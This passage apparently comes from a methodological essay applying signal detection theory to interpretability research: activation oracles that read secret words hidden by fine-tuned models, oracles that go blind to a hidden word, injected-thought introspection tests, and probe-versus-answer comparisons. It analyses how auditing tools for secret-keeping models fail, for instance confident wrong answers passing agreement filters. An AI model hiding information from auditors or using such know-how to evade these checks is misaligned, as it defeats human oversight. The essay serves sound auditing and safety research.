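After accounting for false alarms, the oracle identifies "song" slightly better than "moon" and "leaf", which are equal. "Moon" has the highest hit rate and "song" the lowest because the oracle outputs "moon" far too readily and "song" too rarely.

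These values are on a slightly different scale from the d′ given by the formula above, because whether the oracle picks a word also depends on the other words' scores. An unbiased oracle with the same overall accuracy of 60% would have H = 0.60 and F = 0.20 for every word, which gives 1.1. All three words have higher values, so the oracle's biases made its accuracy understate its sensitivity.

For a single d′ that allows for bias, a researcher can fit a model with a separate preference for each option. *Auditory Sketches*, a study of how well people recognise drastically simplified sounds, does this for four categories of sound and goes one step further by estimating a d′ for each category. (Researchers can analyze models' reports of concepts injected into their own activations in a similar way.)

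In the hidden-word task, accuracy varies enormously from word to word. With Gemma-2-9B, the most frequent of 20 sampled answers was right in 63% of the readings for "jump" and in none for "song" or "wave". For "jump", favoritism is not the explanation. The share of wrong free-text answers that name none of the 20 words rounds to 100%, so at most about 24 of some 4,700 wrong answers can have named any of them. Even if all 24 were "jump", its false-alarm rate would be about 0.4% and its d′ about 3. (The count of wrong answers comes from the oracle's single most probable answer instead of the sampled ones, but the overall accuracy is nearly identical.)

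The zeros for "song" and "wave" are harder to interpret, because the oracle may receive no evidence for these words or may be strongly biased against writing them. A forced-choice confusion matrix for the 20 words would help separate these explanations, since the oracle could no longer give a generic answer instead.

### Agreement between repeated answers

When there is no list of candidate answers, a researcher can sample several answers to the same question and trust only those that recur. In the hidden-word task, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per reading and kept the reading only if at least eight agreed. Of the 19.4% of readings they kept, 94.3% were right, compared with 46.6% of all readings.

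The filter is itself a yes-or-no readout, whose "yes" means that the answer is right. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate follow approximately from the published figures:

H = (0.194 × 0.943)/0.466 ≈ 39%

F = (0.194 × 0.057)/0.534 ≈ 2%

The filter's d′ is therefore about 1.8, and its criterion is strict. It removes nearly all the wrong answers and about six in ten of the right ones. The high precision also depends on how often the oracle was right before filtering. If only 5% of its answers were right and the filter removed the same shares of right and wrong answers, about half of the answers that passed would be wrong. This could easily happen in an audit of a model that may have no secret.

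Samples can also agree because the oracle has a strong default answer. If it writes "secret" whenever it can't find anything, ten samples will agree perfectly and be wrong. With Gemma-2-9B at a low sampling temperature of 0.3, Torrielli and colleagues found that the most frequent answer was right in 22% of readings. The average gap between agreement and accuracy was 61 percentage points, so the samples must have agreed about 83% of the time.

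Raising the sampling temperature to 1.5 shrank the gap to 5 points with almost the same accuracy, and raised the AUC of the agreement from 0.62 to 0.75. The right temperature differs between oracles, so Torrielli and colleagues suggest choosing the one at which average agreement matches accuracy on a few known words, and they found that five words were enough.

However, matching the average doesn't identify which agreed answers are defaults. A default of "secret" is easy to discard, but a default of "moon" would look like a real finding. Repeating the question on activations from other models can reveal such defaults. If the answer is "moon" in 90% of samples for the suspect model and 70% for models that hide something else, the agreement is weak evidence. It is strong evidence if the second figure is 1%.

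An oracle's written confidence doesn't help filter out wrong answers, since the oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" nearly every time. When the researchers instead measured the probabilities of five fixed labels from "very low" to "very high", the most probable label was almost always "very high". But its probability was higher for right answers than for wrong ones, with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.81 across the four oracles. As with yes-or-no questions, the probability was a usable score even though the oracles nearly always favored the same response.

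### Oracles that learn not to name a word

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that oracles trained on the activations of a model that was hiding something read those activations worse than an oracle trained on the ordinary model. An auditor who suspects a model of hiding something might train an oracle on that model's own activations, expecting it to read them better. Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words: book, flag, leaf, moon or wave. They then trained one oracle on activations from the ordinary model and one on activations from each word-hiding model, using the same training questions for every oracle.

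The table shows how often each kind of oracle named the hidden word, averaged over the five words. The target models in this comparison had learned only the word game and gave helpful hints.

| Source of the activations | Oracle trained on the ordinary model | Oracle trained on a model hiding another word | Oracle trained on a model hiding the same word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's hint | 94% | 71% | 35% |
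| A fixed neutral reply | 68% | 4% | under 1% |
| A reply to an unrelated question | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Training on any word-hiding model accounts for 23 points of the fall from 94% to 35%, and training on the one that hides the word in question accounts for the other 36. Only the 36 points reflect a failure specific to that word.

The activations in the first row come from the hint itself, so an oracle could reconstruct a clue about the night sky and guess "moon" from it. In the second row, every model gives the same reply, such as "I understand," which prevents this. With that setup, the oracles trained on word-hiding models almost never named any hidden word, their own or another. So the training did general damage as well, and the 71% in the first row may come largely from reading clues.

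The effect is much smaller when the target models' training is less narrow. When ordinary chat makes up half of the training data, the three figures for hints are 78%, 73% and 66%. For models trained to refuse to reveal the word, they are 44%, 39% and 37%.

Bersia and Gaintseva argue that the blind oracles still contain the hidden word. A linear probe on a late layer of these oracles identified which of the five words the target model was hiding about 93% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Accuracy was nearly the same for the oracle trained on the ordinary model. The blind spot therefore doesn't come from completely losing the information that distinguishes the five words.

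It is less certain that the probe detects the word itself. It reads activations averaged over the oracle's written answer. In about 16% of the hint readings, the oracle trained on the same word gave a closely related word, such as "tree" for "leaf", so a probe could learn to associate "tree" with the leaf model. The same fine-tuned models appear in both the training and test data, so the probe may also be identifying the model rather than the word. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this second problem for their probes on the target models, and it applies here too.

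### A bias against one word or a loss of sensitivity

The leaf oracle could have stopped naming "leaf" for either of two reasons. Its b for that word may have become low, which would make it less likely to write "leaf" whatever it is asked about. Or its answers may have become less responsive to evidence of "leaf", which would lower x.

Exact recovery can't settle this because it gives only hit rates. The drop from 71% to 35% is a shift of 0.94 in z(H). If the z-score of the false-alarm rate had fallen by the same amount, d′ would be unchanged and the whole effect would be bias. But that shift would lower a false-alarm rate of 1% to about 0.05%, and detecting the difference would take thousands of readings from other models.

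The published probabilities are more informative. In the model at the start of this section, lowering b for one word divides its odds, P/(1 − P), by the same factor whatever the activations contain. A pure bias against "leaf" should therefore divide its odds by the same factor on hints as on unrelated questions, where no oracle ever named the word. The table gives this factor, computed from the average probability of the hidden word, for the oracle trained on that word compared with the average of the other four oracles trained on word-hiding models.

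| Word | Odds lower by a factor of: hints | Fixed replies | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| book | 3.7 | 20 | 5.3 |
| moon | 1.6 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| flag | 2.9 | 120 | 1.4 |
| leaf | 4.6 | 16 | 0.7 |
| wave | 3.7 | 2.6 | 1.0 |

For "moon", bias is enough to explain the loss, because the odds fell at least as much on unrelated questions as in the other two settings. Bias is also enough to explain the loss for "book" on hints, but not on fixed replies. For "leaf" and "wave", the odds on hints fell by a factor of about four, while the odds on unrelated questions barely changed or even rose. A constant bias can't explain that difference, so these two oracles seem to have lost sensitivity. The drop for "flag" also looks like mostly a loss of sensitivity.

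The words' ranks in the oracle's output broadly agree. On unrelated questions, the median rank of "moon" was 1,014 for its own oracle and about 170 for the others. But "leaf" ranked slightly better for its own oracle (1,503) than for the others (about 2,110). On hints, "leaf" fell from the top of the list to rank 23.

One measurement suggests response bias for all five words. Bersia and Gaintseva also converted the oracle's hidden state at a late layer into scores for each word, skipping the last steps of processing. By this measure, each hidden word ranked lower in its own oracle than in the other four, even on unrelated questions. There may therefore be some bias against naming "leaf" and "wave" that does not appear in the final probabilities.

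The factors are also rough because an average probability depends heavily on the few readings where the word is likely. In addition, the activations for the unrelated questions still came from models that hide the word, so they may contain a trace of it. A cleaner noise condition would use the leaf oracle's probability for "leaf" on activations from the models that hide the other four words.

One model was trained to hide both "leaf" and "moon". On its hints, the leaf oracle gave "leaf" a probability of 1.1% and "moon" 23.9%, while the moon oracle gave them 6.9% and 14.3%. Both oracles received the same activations, so the difference must come from the oracles. But both words were present in every reading, so these figures are equivalent only to hit rates, and there are no false-alarm rates to compare them with.

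Removing parts of the oracle's training has the same limitation. When the researchers removed the trained weights from layers 18 to 23, the probability of the oracle's own word on hints rose by a factor of 1.5 to 3.0. This is good evidence that those layers contribute to the blind spot. The same test on activations without the word is needed to show whether removing the weights restores sensitivity or just makes the word more likely everywhere.

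Both effects could plausibly come from the leaf oracle's training. The activations it received contained evidence of "leaf", but "leaf" was hardly ever the right answer. The oracle could have learned to ignore that evidence, to avoid the word, or both.

An oracle's confidence does not reveal the blind spot. In one of Bersia and Gaintseva's examples with a fixed reply, the moon oracle gave its top answer a probability of 0.85 and "moon" almost none. The problem is more extreme for models trained to refuse. When a prompt demanded the secret word, the oracles trained on these models never named it, yet the average entropy of their answers was only 0.2 nats, compared with 5.7 for the oracle trained on the ordinary model. At such low entropy, almost all the probability is on one token, so repeated samples would usually give the same wrong answer and pass an agreement filter.

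## Judging reports when the intervention may shift the criterion

Instead of training an oracle, researchers can ask a model about its own activations. To know the right answer, they change the activations, for example by adding a vector for the concept "bread", and then ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. The added vector may give the model something to detect, but it may also make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. In that case, the false-alarm rate measured on trials without an injection is too low, and d′ is too high.

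### The injected-thought experiment

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first posted in October 2025, ran the experiment on Anthropic's Claude models.

1. Record the activations just before the model answers "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for the same request with other words. The difference is the concept vector.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so on half of the trials.
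3. Multiply the vector by a chosen strength and add it at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply.
4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

A trial counted as a success only if the model answered yes, named the concept, claimed detection before mentioning the concept's name, and stayed coherent. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Because success required both detecting and naming the concept, the hit rate for detection alone could be higher. The production models had no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

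The results depend heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey left out the explanation in step 2 and asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the model said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% with one, a d′ of about 0.6. Only two of the 50 replies under injection suggested that the model had detected the concept.

### Why untouched trials can give the wrong false-alarm rate

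*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026), a study of earthquake damage, shows how large the error can be, because it measured false alarms both with and without an added vector. Zhou had a vision-language model classify buildings from photographs as Green, Yellow or Red (unsafe). The model was biased against answering Red. Zhou computed a "fear" vector from pictures of frightening scenes that contained no damaged buildings, and added it while the model assessed the buildings. In the table, the 10 false alarms were calculated from the published d′ and c, and the last row deliberately combines rates from different conditions.

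| Condition | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added vector | 10 of 37 | 0 of 28 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| Fear vector added | 28 of 37 | 10 of 28 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Hits with the vector, false alarms without it | 28 of 37 | 0 of 28 | 2.79 | 0.72 |

The vector mostly made the model readier to say Red, though the last row would suggest that fear almost doubled the model's sensitivity. With so few buildings, the apparent fall in d′ is uncertain. If we treat the two runs as independent, the 95% interval for the change in d′ is about −1.8 to 0.9, while the interval for the change in c is −2.2 to −0.8. A single ROC curve with a z-ROC slope of 0.72 would also pass through both points, so the vector may not have changed the evidence at all.

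Zhou could avoid the mistake because steering the model doesn't change whether a building is safe. In an injected-thought experiment, the model has to detect the injection itself. Every trial with the vector is therefore a signal trial, and only the mixed comparison in the last row is available.

Suppose the evidence on untouched trials lies k standard deviations below the threshold on average. The injection adds an amount e of real evidence that something was injected, and a push b toward "yes" that would affect any question. Then

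z(F) = −k

z(H) = e + b − k

z(H) − z(F) = e + b

The usual d′ includes both the evidence and b, the injection's push toward "yes". To estimate b, researchers can use the same injection while asking an unrelated question whose answer is known to be "no", and measure how far the model shifts toward "yes". They can also replace the concept vector with an unrelated one, although this tests something slightly different.

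### What zero false alarms can establish

An observed false-alarm rate of zero leaves d′ poorly determined, even if the intervention doesn't push the model toward answering "yes". In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) injected 500 concepts into Gemma-3-27B and found that it reported an injection about 39% of the time, with no false alarms. The table uses a similar hit rate, 0.38, with three different numbers of trials without an injection. The first d′ uses the log-linear correction for the false-alarm rate, and the second uses the highest false-alarm rate consistent with the data at 95% confidence.

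| Untouched trials, no false alarms | Corrected F | d′ | Upper bound on F | d′ at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.6% | 1.84 | 9.5% | 1.0 |
| 50 | 1.0% | 2.03 | 5.8% | 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 2.27 | 3.0% | 1.6 |

Because the corrected d′ depends on the number of trials, two studies that both report "0% false positives" can differ by 0.4 in d′ even if their models are identical. Some studies use much larger control sets. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), which extends the experiment to models that process images, Gemma-3-27B raised false alarms in 0.3% of 972 trials. It detected and correctly named the injected concept, without claiming to see it in the image, in 34.7% of trials. Those rates imply a d′ of about 2.3, or 2.0 at the upper bound on the false-alarm rate.

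Untouched trials are still necessary. The base version of Gemma-3-27B, before any training as an assistant, reported an injection in 40% to 42% of injected trials at moderate strengths, much like the assistant version. But it also reported an injection in 42% of untouched trials, so its d′ is about zero. Macar and colleagues trace the difference in d′ between the two versions to later training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

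They also removed the direction in the activations that makes Gemma refuse requests. At a lower injection strength, its hit rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false-alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. They describe this as uncovering a capacity that the model normally fails to show. The new rates give a d′ of 1.8. If the true original false-alarm rate was 1%, d′ was 1.1 before the removal, so sensitivity improved. If it was 0.1%, d′ was already about 1.9, and removing the direction only lowered the threshold. An observed rate of zero can't distinguish these cases unless it comes from thousands of trials without an injection.

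### Unrelated questions under the same injection

Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. This rules out a bias toward "yes" large enough to change those answers, but a smaller bias could still change the answer to the question about injected thoughts. Suppose the injection adds 4 to the logit margin for "yes" on every question. If the margin for the question about injected thoughts is normally −3, it becomes +1 and the answer changes to "yes". If the margin for "Can humans breathe underwater?" is normally −12, it becomes −8 and the answer is still "no", so the unrelated question would not reveal the bias.

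The margins are therefore a better test than the answers. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), a study of small models, injection raised the score for "yes" by about the same amount on the detection question as on questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. The average difference was −0.006 ± 0.033 logits. By this measure, e is zero and all the apparent detection is b. Macar and colleagues report that Godet found something similar in Mistral-22B, although Godet later found that the model could detect injections better than chance in a task without yes-or-no answers.

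Larger models seem to behave differently. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of trials and Llama in 4% to 32%. Neither model reported one in trials without an injection, of which Qwen had 30 and Llama 50. Lederman and Mahowald also read scores for "yes" and "no" from the models' intermediate layers. Injection tended to shift these scores toward "no" on clear factual questions but strongly toward "yes" on the detection question, even in trials where the model went on to deny an injection. This is good evidence against a general push toward "yes", because the scores can show such a push even when it is too small to change the answer.

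The intervention might also push the model toward "yes" only on questions that resemble the one about injected thoughts. To test this, Lederman and Mahowald kept the statement that half the trials were controls but changed what the model had to detect. They asked Qwen whether it could feel hands that the researcher had given it, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At layer 30 and the highest strength, it answered yes to the hands question in 29% of trials and to the cow question in 16.3%.

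The choice of comparison changes d′ more than threefold. The table uses the 53.9% detection rate at layer 30, which is an average over five strengths, so the figures are rough.

| Source of the false-alarm rate | F | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Question about injected thoughts, no injection | 0 of 30 | 2.2 |
| Question about the cow, with injection | 16.3% | 1.1 |
| Question about hands, with injection | 29% | 0.65 |

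None of these is certain to be the right figure. The 29% overstates the false alarms if the hands question has a lower threshold than the question about injected thoughts, and understates them if it has a higher one. But d′ stays above zero for both comparisons at this layer. At many other layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that another model, about which it had no evidence, had been injected. Lederman and Mahowald consider detection reports from those layers doubtful.

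The question about another model was also a poor match because it came in a much longer prompt. An earlier version of their paper treated the gap between the two questions at some layers as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state. They withdrew that interpretation after they asked Qwen about itself in an equally long prompt and its detection rate at the early layers fell to about the same low level. A shorter question about another model still produced fewer "yes" answers than the question about Qwen itself in many settings, but it also introduced an unfamiliar role into the conversation.

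### Unrelated vectors

Injecting a random vector of the same length as the concept vector tests whether any disturbance of that size makes the model say yes. Lindsey found that random vectors had no effect until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength used in the main experiment. Even then, Opus 4.1 reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, random directions produced no reports in 150 trials. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) asked models where in a prompt an injection had occurred, and they named a position no more often with random directions than when nothing was injected.

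These results rule out a response to disturbance in general, but they do not rule out a criterion shift. In Zhou, the fear vector shifted Red answers, while a random vector and a "happiness" vector had no significant effect. A concept vector could likewise push the model toward "yes" even though a random one does not. It is also debatable whether a "yes" to a random vector is a false alarm, because the researcher did inject something. Lindsey accepts that such detections may be genuine even when the model makes up the content.

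Macar and colleagues tested more directly whether some concept vectors point toward "yes". If they did, adding the difference between two concept vectors would favor "yes" in one direction and "no" in the other. But for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, both directions led the model to report an injection, which a push along a single direction can't explain.

Their account of the mechanism doesn't rule out a criterion shift. They identify features in Gemma's later layers that favor a default "No", and find that an injection suppresses them. Many of these features are also active around negative answers in ordinary text. Suppressing them is a criterion shift if they support "No" on every question, but part of detecting the injection if they support it only when nothing unusual has happened. Suppressing the same features while asking unrelated questions would help distinguish these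 cases.

### A calibrated instrument

A random vector can be matched to the real intervention by its effect on the model instead of its length. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, argues that a random direction usually disturbs a model less than a meaningful one of equal length, so matching lengths makes the control too easy. He instead adjusts the random vector until it changes the model's next-word probabilities as much as the real intervention does. This worked well for one of his eight models. For a second, the random vector was about 40% too disruptive, and the other six received random vectors of a fixed length.

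Ferrara's interventions alter parts of the activations without adding a named concept. Each test pairs an altered run with a sham run, in which the model gets the same questions with its activations unaltered. To show that the procedure could detect a real ability, he trained Qwen2.5-7B on 400 random directions to report whether an intervention had taken place. On 100 new directions, the model reported every intervention, and it raised no false alarms in 100 sham trials.

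The result shows that the instrument works, but the published d′ of 5.15 is only the corrected value for a perfect score on a test of this size. If both error rates were 3%, the highest rate consistent with the data, d′ would be about 3.8.

None of the untrained models, which had at most 15 billion parameters, did usefully better than chance. Over 11,216 pairs of trials from two of them, the AUC was about 0.5007. In the smaller test of all eight models, Qwen2.5-7B never reported a change. Mistral-7B reported one in 95% of altered runs and 90% of sham runs, which puts its criterion c at about −1.4. Several models reported a change more often for random vectors than for the real intervention. GLM-4-9B, for example, did so 38% of the time for random vectors and 7% for the real intervention.

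An intervention can also bias the estimate by making some answers unusable. Ferrara's pooled d′ was 0.004 when he dropped pairs with an unreadable answer and −0.122 when he counted unreadable answers as non-detections. Lederman and Mahowald's detection rates also leave out incoherent replies, which strong injections produce more often. For Llama, they kept injection strengths at which as few as 5% of replies were coherent at some layers. A detection rate among coherent replies may not hold for all trials.

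### Why the models guess "apple"

Naming the injected concept is stronger evidence than answering "yes", because a general push toward "yes" doesn't supply the right word, but models also have default answers when asked to name a concept. Of the 4,733 wrong concepts that Qwen3-235B named in Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, 74.8% were "apple". It was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Without any injection, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to "Name a word". Qwen's other wrong guesses also tended to be concrete and pleasant, whatever the researchers had injected.

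A correct name is weak evidence as well, because a vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely in any reply. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, Qwen still reported injections about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at later layers. In the normal set-up, where the injection continued during the reply, wrong guesses appeared about 12 words in and correct ones after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. They conclude that models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and that continued steering later supplies the word.

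This conclusion is plausible for Qwen but may not extend to every model. *Did I See It or Think It?* included a control in which Gemma received the injection and was asked for the first word that came to mind, with no mention of injected thoughts. Gemma named the concept in 3.3% of those trials, compared with 34.7% when it was asked about an injection. The vector can make its own word more likely to appear in the reply, but that effect can't account for most of Gemma's correct answers.

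### Confusion matrices for injected concepts

Another way to avoid the bias toward "yes" is to inject a concept on every trial and ask which one it was. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, did this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and nine concepts. They added the concept's vector only while the model processed the first turn of a conversation, and removed it before asking the question. The model then had to pick a number from a shuffled list of concepts, so a tendency to produce the concept's own word would not help.

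The average probability of "programming" was 99.7% when the researchers had injected it and 43.0% across all nine injections. The second average includes the correct case, and excluding that case gives a false-alarm rate of (9 × 42.97 − 99.71)/8, or 35.9%. The table shows the same calculation for six of the concepts, treating average probabilities as if they were rates.

| Concept | Chosen when injected | Chosen when another concept was injected | z(H) − z(F) | c |
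|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 35.9% | 3.1 | −1.2 |
| Truth | 95.6% | 24.1% | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Love | 38.9% | 0.6% | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Fear | 10.2% | 0.5% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Music | 11.8% | 5.6% | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Death | 5.9% | 11.3% | −0.3 | 1.4 |

Part of the hit rate for "programming" comes from a strong bias, but the model is also most sensitive to that concept. "Love" is almost as easy to detect as "truth", although its hit rate is less than half as high. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues compare concepts by lift, which is the hit rate divided by the average rate across all injections. "Love" has the highest lift, at 8.1, while "programming" has only 2.3. But lift penalises concepts that the model is biased towards. "Programming" has an average rate of 43.0%, so its lift can't exceed 1/0.43, or 2.3, however well the model detects it.

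The biases also depend on the prompt. When the prompt described the injection more poetically and included a text about human introspection, the model chose "death" 89% of the time when that concept was injected, instead of 6%. Across the nine concepts, that prompt gave the highest mutual information between the injected and chosen concept, 1.66 bits out of a possible 3.17.

Prompts had an equally large effect on yes-or-no detection. With a plain description, injection raised the average probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. After the model had read a document arguing that language models can introspect, injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. If these probabilities are treated as false-alarm and hit rates, d′ rose from about 0.1 to 2.2, so the document did more than bias the model toward "yes". With Llama-3.3-70B, however, the same document raised the false-alarm rate to 97% and left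 the model less accurate than chance.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked unrelated questions under injection. Answers to clear factual questions barely changed, but on common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability of "yes" rose by up to 25.8 percentage points. The largest rise for the detection question was 39.1 points, but in several set-ups answers to the misconception questions shifted more than answers to the detection question. When they injected a vector associated with misaligned behavior, answers to ambiguous questions shifted by an average of 16.6 points and answers to the detection question by only 2.0, which they rightly did not count as detection.

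The confusion matrix avoids the bias toward "yes", but it does not show that the model recognises that a concept was injected. Traces of the concept remain in the stored results of the first turn and could make the matching list item stand out, as a word in the prompt might. The table's choices also come from layer 62 of 64, before the last layers weaken the signal, so they are not the answers the model would write. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their evidence does not establish awareness of an internal state, and note that the mutual information was highest where yes-or-no detection was at chance.

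## Comparing a probe with the model's own answers

Many papers claim that language models encode information that their answers don't reflect, usually because a probe classifies cases correctly where the model's own answers fail. But the probe's result is typically an AUC, which needs no threshold, or an accuracy at a threshold fitted to labelled data, while the answers depend on whatever threshold the model has. Suppose a probe and a model's answer scores both have a d′ of 2. The probe's AUC is 0.92. If the model's criterion c is also 2, its answers correctly identify only 16% of the positive cases. Someone who compared 92% with 16% would report a large gap even though the probe and the answers are equally sensitive.

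*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with the answers of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. The probes were more accurate every time, by less than one percentage point in some cases and by more than 20 in one. Liu and colleagues attribute much of this advantage to calibration, meaning that the probes' probabilities matched how often they were right. On two of the three sets, the probe and the answer rarely contradicted each other with confidence. On the third, the models' answers scored 50.4% and 51.1%, about what a constant answer gets when half the statements are true, so accuracy alone can't show whether the answer scores contained any information.

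The probes also had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, while the models answered without any. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs, its answers scored 6.9 and 4.0 points higher than the original model's probes on two datasets and 1.7 points lower on the third.

A probe can be better calibrated than a model's stated confidence without being better at ranking. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes to predict whether a model's forecasts of world events would be correct. The probe and the model's stated confidence ranked the forecasts about equally well, with AUCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The typical mismatch between confidence and accuracy was 4.4 points for the probe and 9.3 for the model. Rescaling the stated confidence could correct such a mismatch without access to the activations.

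### A probe at 98.2% and answers at 45.1%

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen 2.5 7B to judge whether patients' messages described a medical hazard. The model identified 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%), while a linear probe on its activations had an AUC of 98.2%. They describe this as a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

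The subtraction mixes a hit rate with an AUC, so it can't be interpreted without the answers' false-alarm rate. If the variances are equal, the probe's AUC corresponds to a d′ of about 3.0. The answers, with a hit rate of 45.1%, would be just as sensitive if their false-alarm rate were about 0.1%, which is at most one of the 256 harmless messages. In that case, the model's caution in answering would explain the whole gap.

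The abstract omits the false-alarm rate, but a table in the paper gives it as 40 of the 256 harmless messages, or 15.6%. The answers therefore have a d′ of 0.89, with a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 1.2, and a criterion of 0.57. At the same false-alarm rate, a probe with a d′ of 3.0 would detect about 97% of the hazards. The answers' threshold explains very little of the gap between them and the probe, because the best threshold at their d′ would raise their balanced accuracy only from 65% to 67%.

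It is less clear whether the gap is between what the model knows and what it does. The researchers detected hazards in the model's free-text replies by searching for phrases such as "call your doctor", which missed replies that advised a care coordinator to contact the patient's provider. A refined search raised the hit rate from 45.1% to 72.9%, so about half of the hazards counted as missed were in replies that the first search had misclassified. A more lenient search can also add false alarms. For Steerling-8B, the other model in the study, the refined search added 11 hits and 7 false alarms.

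The probe's figure pools messages from two sources with different hazard rates. A physician wrote 200 of the messages, 66% of them hazardous, and the other 200 came from real patients, 6% of them hazardous. A readout that labelled all the physician-written messages hazardous, and no others, would get an accuracy of 80% and an AUC of 0.83. The probe's accuracy was 96%, or about 15 errors, so it must detect more than the source. But its AUC was already 0.96 at the first of the 28 layers, which suggests that the wording of the messages is nearly enough to identify the hazardous ones. Testing a text-only classifier on each source separately would show how much the later layers add.

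Pooling the two sources also inflates d′ for the model's answers. The pooled d′ is 0.89, compared with 0.38 on the physician-written messages and 0.63 on the real ones. The pooled value is higher because the model raised more alarms, both correct and false, on the source with more hazards.

Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the answers by steering the model's activations. The best setting turned 19 of the 79 misses into hits and 4 of the 65 hits into misses, which brought the hit rate to 56%. These counts cover only hazardous messages, so they don't show whether false alarms also increased. If steering also raised the false-alarm rate from 16% to 23%, sensitivity would be unchanged and the model would only be reporting hazards more readily.

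The clinical study at least scores the probe and the answers on the same label, which *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) does not do. That study planted errors in the early steps of arithmetic problems. Its probes distinguished corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUC above 0.98 in all five model variants, but the same probes were near chance at predicting which corrupted problems would end in a wrong answer. The paper calls this "knowing but not saying". However, the models only had to continue the calculation and, in some runs, state their confidence. A fair comparison would require asking the model whether an earlier step contains an error and computing the AUC of its yes-or-no margin.

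### A verdict lost at the threshold

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, made that comparison on a different task. In each of 1,200 trials, they gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a candidate conclusion and asked it to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. The conclusion was valid in half of the trials, and in the other half a single change, such as a negation, had made it invalid. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

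A linear probe reached an AUC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 89.8%. The problems came from 30 logical structures, and Villuri and colleagues always tested the probe on one they had left out of its training.

They then measured the logit margin for YES over NO, without any training. Valid conclusions tended to get higher margins than invalid ones (AUC 0.887), but every margin was positive, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold of zero. That standard deviation covers both groups together. The criterion c uses the smaller standard deviation within each group, which puts it at about −6.

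To correct the model's answers, Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on 29 structures and tested it on the thirtieth. The new threshold was about 2.9 instead of 0, and accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. This is close to the 80% that signal detection theory predicts for the best threshold at an AUC of 0.887. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and needed no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid.

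Estimating the offset from inputs without content raised accuracy only to 55.9%. Neutral inputs can therefore give a wrong estimate of a model's threshold, as they can of an oracle's.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect as the new threshold. It reduced the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01 and raised accuracy to 81.9%, while the AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any threshold on the original margins could achieve, so the reasoning probably added new computation.

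The researchers varied the wording, answer labels and order of the options for five models to see whether thresholds explain differences between prompts more generally. Across the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell as the distance between the average margin and the threshold grew (rank correlation −0.93). When that distance exceeded about two standard deviations, accuracy was at chance, however well the margins ranked the cases.

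Signal detection theory predicts this pattern if d′ stays roughly constant, so the informative result is how little the ranking changed. Within each model, accuracy varied two to eight times as much as the margin's AUC. A threshold fitted for one wording also worked poorly for another when the two wordings' offsets differed by two standard deviations, much as probe thresholds can fail on new data.

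The offset could come from how much evidence the model requires before answering YES, or from a preference for the word itself. Qwen3-0.6B still answered mostly YES when the researchers negated the question, which suggests a preference for the word. Reversed questions like those Dong and colleagues used could measure how much each contributes.

### What still requires internal access

Villuri and colleagues say the difference between the probe and the margin is the part that still requires access to the activations. The table adds d′, computed from the AUCs.

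| Model | AUC, margin | AUC, probe | d′, margin | d′, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.887 | 0.964 | 1.71 | 2.54 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.979 | 0.989 | 2.88 | 3.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.980 | 0.989 | 2.90 | 3.24 |

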